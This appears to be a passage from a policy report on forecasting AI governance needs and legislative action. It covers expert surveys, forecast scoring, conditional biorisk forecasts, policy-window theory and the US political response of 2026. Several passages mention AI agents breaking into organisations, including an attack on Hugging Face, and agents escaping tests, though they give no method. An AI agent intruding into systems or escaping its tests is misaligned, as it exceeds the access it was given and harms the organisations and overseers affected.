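| Statement | Desirability (average out of 5) | Probability (average out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
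| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Safety concerns severely restrict larger AI models | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| AI outpaces governments over ten years and leaves regulatory gaps | 1.67 | 4.18 |

About 86% of the experts thought robust global governance desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. The desirability ratings are close to a judgement about policy needs, and the probability ratings are closer to a forecast of political outcomes, so a Policy Delphi is a convenient way to separate the two. The row on the AI Office may be the most useful to a budget official. The panel considered enforcement resources the most important item on its list, but had only limited confidence that the AI Office, the main enforcer, would get them.

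Answers also depended on the form of the question. The experts rated citizen participation highly when they judged it on its own, but put it last when they had to rank five priorities for AI governance. The ranking is more useful to a government that can fund only two measures.

The panel was small, and only about one in nine people invited answered the first round. Three of the 29 participants came from industry, and only one of those took part in the second round, in which 80% of respondents opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues argue that this imbalance affects the finding about enforcement less because companies also want legal certainty. That is plausible, but a company may want clear rules without wanting a well-funded inspector. The second round also asked new questions and admitted new people, so panellists could not revise their first answers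 after seeing the group's. The study is therefore best read as two linked surveys with unusually good written comments. It identifies options and reasons, but its percentages are weak evidence of what European experts in general think.

### A survey of 350 foreign policy experts

A larger sample makes the percentages less subject to chance, but not necessarily more representative. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey about AI and world order in 2035. It received 362 responses from people recruited mostly among CFR's own members, 237 of whom completed every section. Among those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. While 73% considered themselves familiar with international relations, only 39% considered themselves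 familiar with technical developments in AI.

Respondents used a 0–100 slider to rate how coherent they expected international AI governance to be. At one end, all major countries follow common, enforced rules, and at the other, each has its own competing framework. More than 80% chose the fragmented side. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with AI. The European panel had been similarly pessimistic two years earlier, so this worry is not confined to one profession or continent. But that question covered regulators, courts and "civic infrastructure" in all countries at once, so a government can't use the answers to decide whether to hire judges or software inspectors.

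The experts disagreed much more about who will be able to build the most advanced AI. Some 46% expected two or three developers to keep that ability, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Only 10% placed the slider near the middle, so an average would describe a future that few experts expected. A policy designed for that future could fail in both of the more likely ones.

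Age accounts for some of this split. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over, so a younger CFR membership would have changed the headline figure. Brandt and Segal also suggest that respondents may have understood "diffusion" differently. The scale had descriptions only at its two ends, so someone who expected ten developers had to guess where to put the slider.

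CFR also asked how certain events would change respondents' estimates if they happened within three years. More than 70% said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. CFR summarized this as a finding that an accident is "the most likely trigger for change". But respondents had judged only what would follow an accident, not how probable one was or whether something else was more likely to prompt action.

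One item in the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, was worded more precisely. Respondents rated, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", the chance that by 2035 a treaty would be in force that places binding obligations on the development or deployment of advanced AI and includes verification beyond voluntary reporting. In 2035 people will be able to check whether such a treaty exists, but they will still struggle to say who was right, because someone who meant 5% and someone who meant 25% could both have chosen "unlikely".

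### Scoring a probability

Stating forecasts as numbers removes that ambiguity. The most common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

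The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the true probability is p but reports f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first term is smallest when f equals p. Exaggerating a danger to get a minister's attention, or playing it down to avoid looking foolish, therefore worsens the expected score.

The Brier score is less suitable than the logarithmic score for forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, almost the same, although the first forecaster's probability was ten times higher. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at 4.6 and 6.9. For this reason Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024),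 in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, recommend the logarithmic score for forecasts of catastrophes.

### Estimating what a policy would prevent

A probability of harm does not by itself show that a policy is needed, because the policy might make no difference. Forecasters therefore ask for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome on the assumption that some event occurs or some policy is adopted. The estimated benefit is a subtraction:

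benefit = P(harm without the policy) − P(harm with the policy).

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the experts' median answers.

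| Assumption | Probability of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of practical knowledge | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a specified dangerous ability | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The estimated benefit of the safeguards is the difference between the last two rows, 0.85 percentage points a year. Subtracting 0.4% from 1.5% would be wrong because those figures are based on different assumptions about AI. Comparing 0.4% with the baseline would be worse, since it would make the safeguards look harmful.

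Even the correct subtraction is approximate, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the experts' estimates of the difference. The safeguards also came as a package, so it is unclear from the two figures whether most of the benefit comes from the AI companies' measures or from the screening. And the benefit applies only if AI gives people the dangerous ability. A government that thinks there is a one in five chance of that, and that the safeguards would otherwise achieve nothing, should expect a reduction of 0.17 points.

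Such numbers look small, partly because they cover a single year. If the risk is f each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. An annual risk of 1.25% becomes about 12% over a decade, and 0.4% becomes about 4%. People tend to underestimate how quickly risk accumulates, so a minister who sees only the annual figures may dismiss them too readily.

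To compare the policy's benefit with its cost, an analyst also has to estimate how severe the harm would be. Cutting the annual risk of an event that kills at least 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points would prevent an average of at least 850 deaths a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates for a different scenario that a rise in annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6% would be equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. That implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. If the true figure were 200,000, the benefit of preventing the same rise in risk would be a tenth as large. Officials should therefore question the estimate of severity as closely as the forecast.

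### The half that nobody can check

If a government adopts the safeguards, nobody can observe what would have happened in 2028 without them, so the forecast that assumed their absence can't be scored, and vice versa. The estimated benefit depends on both forecasts, but only one can be tested. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record despite being very poor at the forecasts that can't be tested.

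For rare events, even the testable half provides little information. A risk of 1.25% a year means one epidemic in about 80 years on average, and 0.4% means one in 250. A few years without an epidemic are likely under either estimate.

Researchers can test both halves if they can assign people to groups at random. Active Site, a non-profit, did this in 2025 with 153 novices who attempted a set of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results.

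| | Median forecast of novices who would complete the core tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to add 15 percentage points, but it had no measurable effect. Had the trial included only the group without AI, they would have seemed somewhat too optimistic about novices. Comparing the groups showed that they had misjudged the effect of AI. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not settle what current models can do.

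A government can sometimes test forecasts of a rule's effects by introducing the rule in stages, with a lottery to decide which companies or regions come first. It can then score the forecasts against the difference between those that have the rule and those still waiting for it. This works for inspections, reporting duties and training schemes, where results appear within months. Forecasts about a catastrophe that might happen once a century can't be tested this way, so confidence in them has to rest on the forecasters' record with similar but more frequent events.

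### When a policy is a sign of danger

Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead. They estimate how likely harm is given that a policy exists, but a government wants to know what would happen if it introduced the policy. The two can differ because governments tend to pass strict laws when they already see danger, so harm can be more likely where a strict law exists even if the law reduces it.

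Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or mild. Parliament passes a safety law 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is mild. In both cases the law halves the risk of a disaster.

| | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 10% | 5% |
| AI is mild | 1% | 0.5% |
| What a forecaster should answer, not knowing which | 2.8% | 4.1% |

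The bottom row follows from the assumptions, although it looks like a mistake. Learning that the law has passed makes the forecaster 80% confident that AI is dangerous, so the forecast is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 4.1%. Without the law, AI is probably mild, and a similar calculation gives 2.8%. Introducing the law regardless of circumstances would reduce the average risk from 5.5% to 2.75%, but an official who subtracted one forecast from the other would wrongly conclude that the law raises the risk by 1.3 points.

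The bias can also work in the opposite direction. If careful countries both pass AI laws and train their officials well, a forecaster may expect less harm where there is a law, even if the law does nothing.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. The median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The trial would not cause an outbreak, but its result would change what people believed about AI. People are unlikely to confuse evidence of a risk with a cause of it when the condition is a trial, but they can easily do so when the condition is a law.

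Specifying the danger before introducing the policy reduces the problem. Williams and colleagues did this by telling participants what AI could do before adding the safeguards. Some ambiguity remains, because a world in which major economies agree to compulsory screening may also have more competent governments. An organiser could reduce it further by specifying how the policy comes about, for instance through a single close vote, with everything before the vote the same in both versions of the scenario.

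### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Few people have kept long-range forecasts long enough to score them. Tetlock and colleagues found some in an old research project. In 1988 and 1997, small groups had estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts could be scored in 2022.

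Specialists made better forecasts about nuclear weapons than educated people from other fields, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, while the others were wrong 45% of the time. Both groups forecast borders less well, and specialists had no advantage there. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

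The results for nuclear weapons rest on little evidence. Only 15 of the participants counted as specialists, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that they picked subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a chance. The study disproves the claim that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead, but it does not establish how often people can.

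Its results on nuclear war are more worrying, because they show that forecasters can score well when no catastrophe occurs even if they underestimate the risk. In 1997, the specialists gave an average probability of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had.

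AI capabilities change quickly, and experts have repeatedly underestimated them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in a difficult programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. Most participants in the biological-risk study likewise thought that AI would not match the team of virologists until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

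The same kinds of experts overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. One trial is not enough to establish a pattern, but people may underestimate how fast AI improves on tests while overestimating how quickly better scores change what people can do. If so, correcting the first answer in the chain from capability to remedy could require the opposite correction to the next two. A government that moved every expert forecast five years earlier would be right about the tests but might misjudge the harm.

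This may also explain an oddity in the biological forecasts. The experts had said the annual risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI then matched them, yet the later panel that Parry and colleagues questioned still put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. Different people made the two forecasts, the later one used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and some respondents may not have known about the test. But if the first panel had been right about what the test meant, one would expect the later forecast to be higher. Conditional forecasts like this are worth revisiting when the condition comes true, because that is the easiest time to find out whether the forecasters still believe them.

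A median also conceals disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Argument does not seem to narrow the differences much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave specialists and superforecasters four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another about threats to humanity, and neither group changed its forecasts much. The forecasters in the laboratory study did converge after seeing both the trial's results and one another's estimates. Funding an experiment may be more useful to a government with a divided panel than holding another meeting.

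### Turning a need into a question

Nobody could score the prediction "Europe will need a new AI regulator by 2030". A claim about need combines a forecast, a claim about what would have happened otherwise and a value judgement, and only the forecast can be checked on a particular date. If Europe creates the regulator and no disaster follows, the regulator may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent. If Europe does not create it and a disaster follows, people will dispute whether a regulator would have helped and whether the harm was serious enough to count.

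Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will a new regulator be needed?" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "needed" means. A precise question can still fail later for practical reasons. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, points out in an essay that the data may be secret or untrustworthy, or that an agency may have stopped collecting them.

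One way around the problem is to let a panel decide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* does this for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any mental work as well as a skilled person. Its experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. A government could ask forecasters whether most members of a named panel will agree in 2030 that the lack of a regulator left a serious harm unaddressed. The forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinions, which depend partly on its membership and recent news.

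Such questions are also easy to misreport. The institute once asked experts what share of its panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the expected share of panellists is different from the probability of rapid progress. An expert who is sure that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance of rapid progress by then. The institute later corrected its wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

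It is usually better to break the need into parts. One example is the duty to warn organisations that an AI agent has entered their systems, which the incidents of 2026 suggest is missing.

| Part of the claim | Better question |
|---|---|
| There will be harm | Of the organisations in the EU known to have suffered an intrusion by another company's AI agent in 2029, will at least half have waited more than 72 hours for a warning after that company found out? |
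| Existing law will not deal with it | On 1 January 2029, will EU law require the company to warn them within 72 hours? |
| The remedy would help | What share will have waited more than 72 hours if the EU has such a rule in force by then, and what share if it has not, given the same AI systems in use? |
| The harm is serious enough | Not a forecast: legislators state beforehand what share they would tolerate, and at what cost |

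The second row is a forecast of legislation, so it needs different evidence from the other rows. The organiser would also have to name who will judge the answers, set a minimum number of cases and choose a fallback in case the records do not exist.

The policy must not change how much of the harm is recorded. A duty to warn victims would reveal more intrusions, so a question that counted reported intrusions would make the duty appear to cause intrusions. The share of victims who waited too long for a warning is a safer measure, but without the duty, victims who were never warned may not appear in the records. An auditor with access to a sample of developers' logs could find some of them, but a government would have to arrange that access before the period the forecast covers.

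## Forecasting when governments will act

Policy demand is harder to forecast than policy need. Even if society clearly needs a duty to warn the victims of AI agents, whether a parliament passes a law creating one by 2029 depends partly on elections, lobbying and what other crises take up legislators' time.

In November 2026, a spying scandal involving Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, led both parties in the US Congress to push for export controls in the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A forecaster might have expected Congress to concentrate on AI safety instead, because AI agents had broken into several organisations that summer. Nobody could have predicted the scandal from the capabilities of AI.

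### How a policy window opens

The best-known account of when governments act comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He described problems, proposals and politics as separate streams that develop at their own speeds. A law becomes likely in a policy window, a short period when a pressing problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, compare the possible solutions and choose the best.

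Officials can attend to only a few of the problems they know about, and a disaster can suddenly change their priorities. Proposals develop much more slowly. Specialists publish them, test them on colleagues, revise them after criticism and try again, a process Kingdon called "softening up". According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), the proposals that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable, and acceptable to specialists, the public and elected politicians. Politics changes with elections, lobbying and the national mood.

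Political attention shifts faster than people can draft proposals, so they usually have to prepare them before anyone in power wants them. *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022) quotes a policy analyst interviewed by Kingdon who compared advocates to "surfers waiting for the big wave". Sometimes only two of the three streams meet, as in Kingdon's example of a problem and a receptive government with no workable proposal.

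Some policy windows open on a known date, such as when a programme comes up for renewal, while others open without notice after a disaster or scandal. Cairney and Zahariadis conclude that major policy change is difficult to predict. They also ask whether anyone can measure Kingdon's streams precisely, or whether his account is mainly a flexible metaphor. A flexible metaphor is of little use to forecasters, because once a law has passed, anyone can say that a window must have been open.

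A forecaster could make the theory testable by asking beforehand whether a drafted bill exists, whether party leaders have scheduled a vote and whether enough legislators support the bill. If all three answers are yes and the bill still fails, the theory is incomplete.

Governments sometimes act before a disaster. Fehsenfeld (2021) cites a study of ten pension decisions in four countries. In many of those decisions, governments imposed costs on current voters to keep pensions stable in the long run. Acting early may be easier on pensions than on AI, because officials can predict the number of future pensioners far more accurately than they can predict what AI systems will do.

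### How long attention lasts

Public concern can disappear before a government has finished responding to it. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines, often as another problem draws attention, and afterwards the issue regains attention only occasionally.

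Downs expected only some problems to follow this course. These usually harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and don't excite people for long. The AI agents' break-ins fit the first two conditions fairly well, because they directly harmed only a few organisations and many people find AI useful. They fit the third less well, because AI companies keep producing new and dramatic events. Concern about data centres' electricity use may last longer than concern about rogue agents, because households get regular electricity bills.

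Downs based his theory on observation rather than a statistical test. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of it using records of 2,071 occasions when the US government created, replaced or closed a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982. In almost every policy area, these changes had a clear peak. For example, 67% of the changes in environmental organisations fell in the 1970s and early 1980s. The peaks came during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern.

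In the areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the two periods, activity was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it. The general growth of the federal government may explain part of this increase. Even so, the result suggests that an agency founded during a brief period of concern can keep working on a problem after most voters have lost interest. To forecast the lasting effect of an AI scare, it may be more useful to ask whether governments will create an agency than how high public concern will rise.

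Polls in 2026 showed widespread concern about AI. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In Britain, 61% supported slowing AI development and three quarters believed AI companies faced too little regulation, according to a YouGov poll that The National reported on the same month. One in three named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from 15% a year earlier.

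Such answers show what people think but not how much they care, because a respondent can support regulation without giving up anything else. Exit polls come closer to measuring priorities. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, cites one in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress in November. But this question covered two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity prices and one afraid of extinction could have given the same answer. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These votes are strong evidence of demand, but a local limit on data centres would do little to stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer on another continent.

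Polls may be of little use in forecasting when a government will act, as Britain shows. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass laws much more easily than an American president can. Yet the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) listed no bill on the most advanced AI models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill. In Kingdon's terms, Britain had a recognised problem and public support, but ministers had not made legislation a priority.

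### How long legislation has taken

The delay between a harm and a law depends heavily on when the count starts. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The following June, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The law came about nine months after the deaths, but five years after reformers first introduced a bill. Someone in 1936 could have forecast much of the law's content by reading the pending bill, but could not have known that a poisonous medicine would lead Congress to pass it.

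Delays are much longer if we count from the invention of a technology. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the United States passed its first federal aviation law 23 years later. These examples don't give us an average delay to expect for AI, because historians tend to write about famous inventions and successful laws.

Governments reacted to ChatGPT much faster, although at very different speeds. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022.

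| Response | Days after release | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority orders a halt to processing Italians' data | 120 | Existing privacy law |
| China's interim rules on generative AI take effect | 258 | New rules under existing statutes |
| President Biden signs an executive order on AI | 334 | Existing presidential powers |
| EU duties on general-purpose AI models begin to apply | 976 | A new statute |

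The quickest responses relied on powers that governments already had. To estimate how soon a government could respond to a new AI system, a forecaster should therefore look first at what its regulators can do without a new statute. But the quick responses were also short-lived. Italy lifted its restriction within a month, after OpenAI had made changes, and Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. The European duties took longest, but no single official can cancel them.

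An estimate of the average delay should include governments that have not legislated yet. Suppose two countries pass AI laws after 10 and 30 months, and two others still have none after 48. The average for the completed laws is 20 months, but that is a poor forecast for a typical country, since half of the four have already gone 48 months without a law. Statisticians call the unfinished cases censored and use methods that count each one as "at least 48 months" instead of leaving it out. Because AI law is young, a large share of cases are unfinished, so averages that omit them underestimate how long governments take.

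### The political response of 2026

By mid-September 2026 there were plenty of American proposals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described three Senate proposals that had no timetable for a vote: a "kill switch" for AI systems, a ban on superintelligence and a safety bill. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but warned that the process might be slow. On 28 September, News From The States (2026), in *'Dumbfounds us all'*, judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one measure before the November elections, a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

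The White House moved faster because it did not seek legislation. That month President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP notes that the accord left open the possibility of later regulation. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel resembles one recommendation from RAND's 2025 crisis exercise, but this does not show that the exercise influenced either government.

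The elections then changed who would control Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate from January 2027. These majorities make hearings and investigations very likely, because committee chairs can start them without the president's consent. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* reports that leading House Democrats had already asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

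Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need two thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes. National Law Review therefore expects that many of the proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. The Democrats also disagree about whether AI companies should need a licence and when they should be liable for harm. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it might take work from their own committees.

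Most of the leading ideas were in circulation before the event that drew attention to them.

| Response | Where it came from | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports and audits for AI developers | The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face | Pending, with one co-author rewriting it |
| A ban on superintelligence | A bill introduced in September, based on an older campaign | Pending |
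| Voluntary audits | Companies' and researchers' earlier proposals | In the White House accord |
| Tighter limits on chip exports to China | Several bills already before Congress | Under negotiation for the defence bill |

This pattern supports Kingdon's view that people develop policy solutions before a problem creates demand for them. It also suggests that the content of a future law is easier to forecast than its date. In early July 2026, a careful reader of the FRONTIER Act could have guessed that a serious incident would increase demand for reports and audits, but could not have known that about 700 agents would attack Hugging Face that month or that chip exports would be competing for attention by November.

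Even so, the drafted proposals do not fully match the need. The clearest gap exposed by the summer's break-ins was that no one had a duty to warn the organisations that the agents had entered. Crowell & Moring describe several bills that would make developers report incidents and others that would let victims sue, but none that clearly requires such a warning.

The states may act sooner than Congress. Lau and colleagues note that the Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and National Law Review expects the laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois to keep setting the practical standard for companies. But Congress is acting on some issues related to AI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protection for electricity customers against the costs of data centres. Within three weeks of the first reports of the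 Nvidia scandal, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. The department used powers it already had, and it may have been preparing the rule before the scandal.

The September forecasts that Congress would pass little before the elections were correct, but they were also easy to make. Only about 2% of the bills introduced in recent Congresses have become law. Someone who gave each of 100 bills a 2% chance, two of which passed, would have an average Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent and requires no knowledge of AI. A fair test would compare a forecaster with that simple rule:

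skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ score of the simple rule).

A forecaster with an average score of 0.015 on the same bills would have a skill of about 0.23, because that score is about 23% lower than the simple rule's and lower scores are better. Without such a comparison, a good record on AI legislation may only show that the forecaster usually answered "no".

### Whether to bet on one future

Better AI forecasts do not necessarily lead to better preparation for these windows. In *Powerless Predictions* (May 2025), the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued that the people who predict AI progress and the people who promote AI policy rarely use each other's work. He wrote that almost nobody works on the political strategy that connects prediction to advocacy. Some policy professionals told him that this work happens in secret, but he doubted it because past campaigns showed little sign of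 it.

He thinks prediction matters more in AI policy than in most fields. AI can change while an organisation is still drafting a proposal, politicians have few fixed positions on it, and strong economic and geopolitical interests usually block new rules except during short windows. An organisation therefore needs to guess which window will open and prepare for it.

Leicht's remedy is for each organisation to bet most of its work on one specific trajectory. A group that expected job losses to come first would ally itself with unions, hire labour specialists and develop policies for displaced workers years in advance. When the losses came, politicians would regard it as a serious voice rather than a newcomer exploiting a trend. If another problem came first, the group might become nearly irrelevant, a risk Leicht considers worth taking.

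He supports the diagnosis with several failures, three of which are easy to check.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. The main danger to the order was the 2024 election, though Leicht blames advocates for not foreseeing that AI safety would become partisan. Anyone who gave Trump an even chance of winning should have considered the order fragile, whatever they expected of AI, and better forecasts of AI capabilities would not have protected it.

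The California bill SB 1047 supports Leicht's argument better. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting among other things that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. Leicht argues that the drafters should have allowed for compute thresholds becoming less precise. A technical forecast could have improved the drafting here. A year later, however, Newsom signed a narrower act by the same sponsor. Leicht (2024) had warned in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that opponents of SB 1047 would probably be more effective the next time. They may have helped to keep the second act narrow, but they did not stop it. In hindsight, the failed bill looks like part of the softening up that Kingdon described.

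The third case is the series of international AI safety summits. The first, held in Britain in 2023, focused on severe risks. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the focus had moved to investment and adoption, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Leicht says advocates had not foreseen how growing economic use of AI would change governments' incentives. There was earlier evidence of France's position. In 2023, while the French company Mistral was building general-purpose models, France resisted strict EU rules for such models.

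These cases support Leicht's complaint that advocates lacked a political strategy. They give less support to betting on one AI trajectory, because two of the three depended mainly on elections and national interests. He also chose examples of failure, so they can't show how often organisations with broader strategies succeed.

A simple calculation shows when a bet on one policy window is worth making. Suppose exactly one of four windows will open, and all four are equally likely. A specialist has a 40% chance of getting its policy adopted if its window opens and no chance otherwise. A generalist has a 10% chance whichever window opens.

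| Four organisations | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each specialises in a different window | 40% |
| All stay general | 34% |
| All specialise in the same window | 22% |

A single specialist and a single generalist have the same overall chance of success, 10%. A group gains from specialising only if its members choose different predictions. If they all follow the same fashionable one, the group does worse than a group of generalists. Leicht concedes that his strategy is not robust for any one organisation, and hopes that funders and new groups will make the field robust. That could fail if a few funders pay for most of the work and share the same view of the future. The invented figures also rest on the optimistic assumption that each organisation's success is independent of the others'.

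Events in 2026 give both sides some support. Leicht had suggested that the first major misuse of AI or the first widely noticed job losses would open a window. The windows that mattered most in 2026 concerned electricity prices, a spying scandal and agents that escaped from tests. A group that had prepared only for job losses would have had little to offer in September. Incident reports and outside audits, which would be useful in several futures, appeared in many of the leading proposals. But people who had spent years on chip exports had detailed bills ready in November, so some narrow bets did become valuable.

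A government has a stronger reason to hedge than an advocacy group does, because another think tank can replace one that makes the wrong bet, but a country has only one interior ministry. Leicht's 2024 article recommended something closer to hedging. He argued that advocates had used too much political capital on binding rules for dangers that did not yet exist, and that building AI safety institutes would have met less resistance while giving governments expertise for later opportunities to make policy.

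The American institute's history mostly supports him. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 but did not close it. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that House Republicans hoped to pass a bill before January that would establish the center by law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The institute, which began under Biden, could therefore gain a firmer legal basis from his opponents, although its purpose has changed.

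### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast of AI legislation can alter its own chances. If analysts announce that a bill will probably pass, opponents may hire more lobbyists. Suppose the chance of passage depends on the published forecast p as follows:

actual chance = 0.5 − 0.4p.

If a forecaster announces a 50% chance that a government will act, opponents react and the chance falls to 30%. If the forecaster announces 30%, they relax and the chance rises to 38%. Only a forecast of about 36% stays correct after people react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a forecast exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the number announced. Finding it is harder, because the forecaster has to know how people will react.

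Sometimes people's reaction to a forecast makes it come true. Cairney and Zahariadis describe how participants crowd around a major bill once it looks likely to pass, often to attach their own proposals. A forecast of 80% may then attract enough supporters to make 80% accurate, while a forecast of 10% for the same bill may keep them away and also be accurate. The forecaster therefore could not decide which one to publish on accuracy alone.

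Leicht mentions a similar suspicion about predictions of rapid AI progress. If officials read that a rival country will soon build superintelligence, they may remove safety rules and pay for more data centres, which brings the predicted race closer. This effect would be hard to prove, since companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to hurry.

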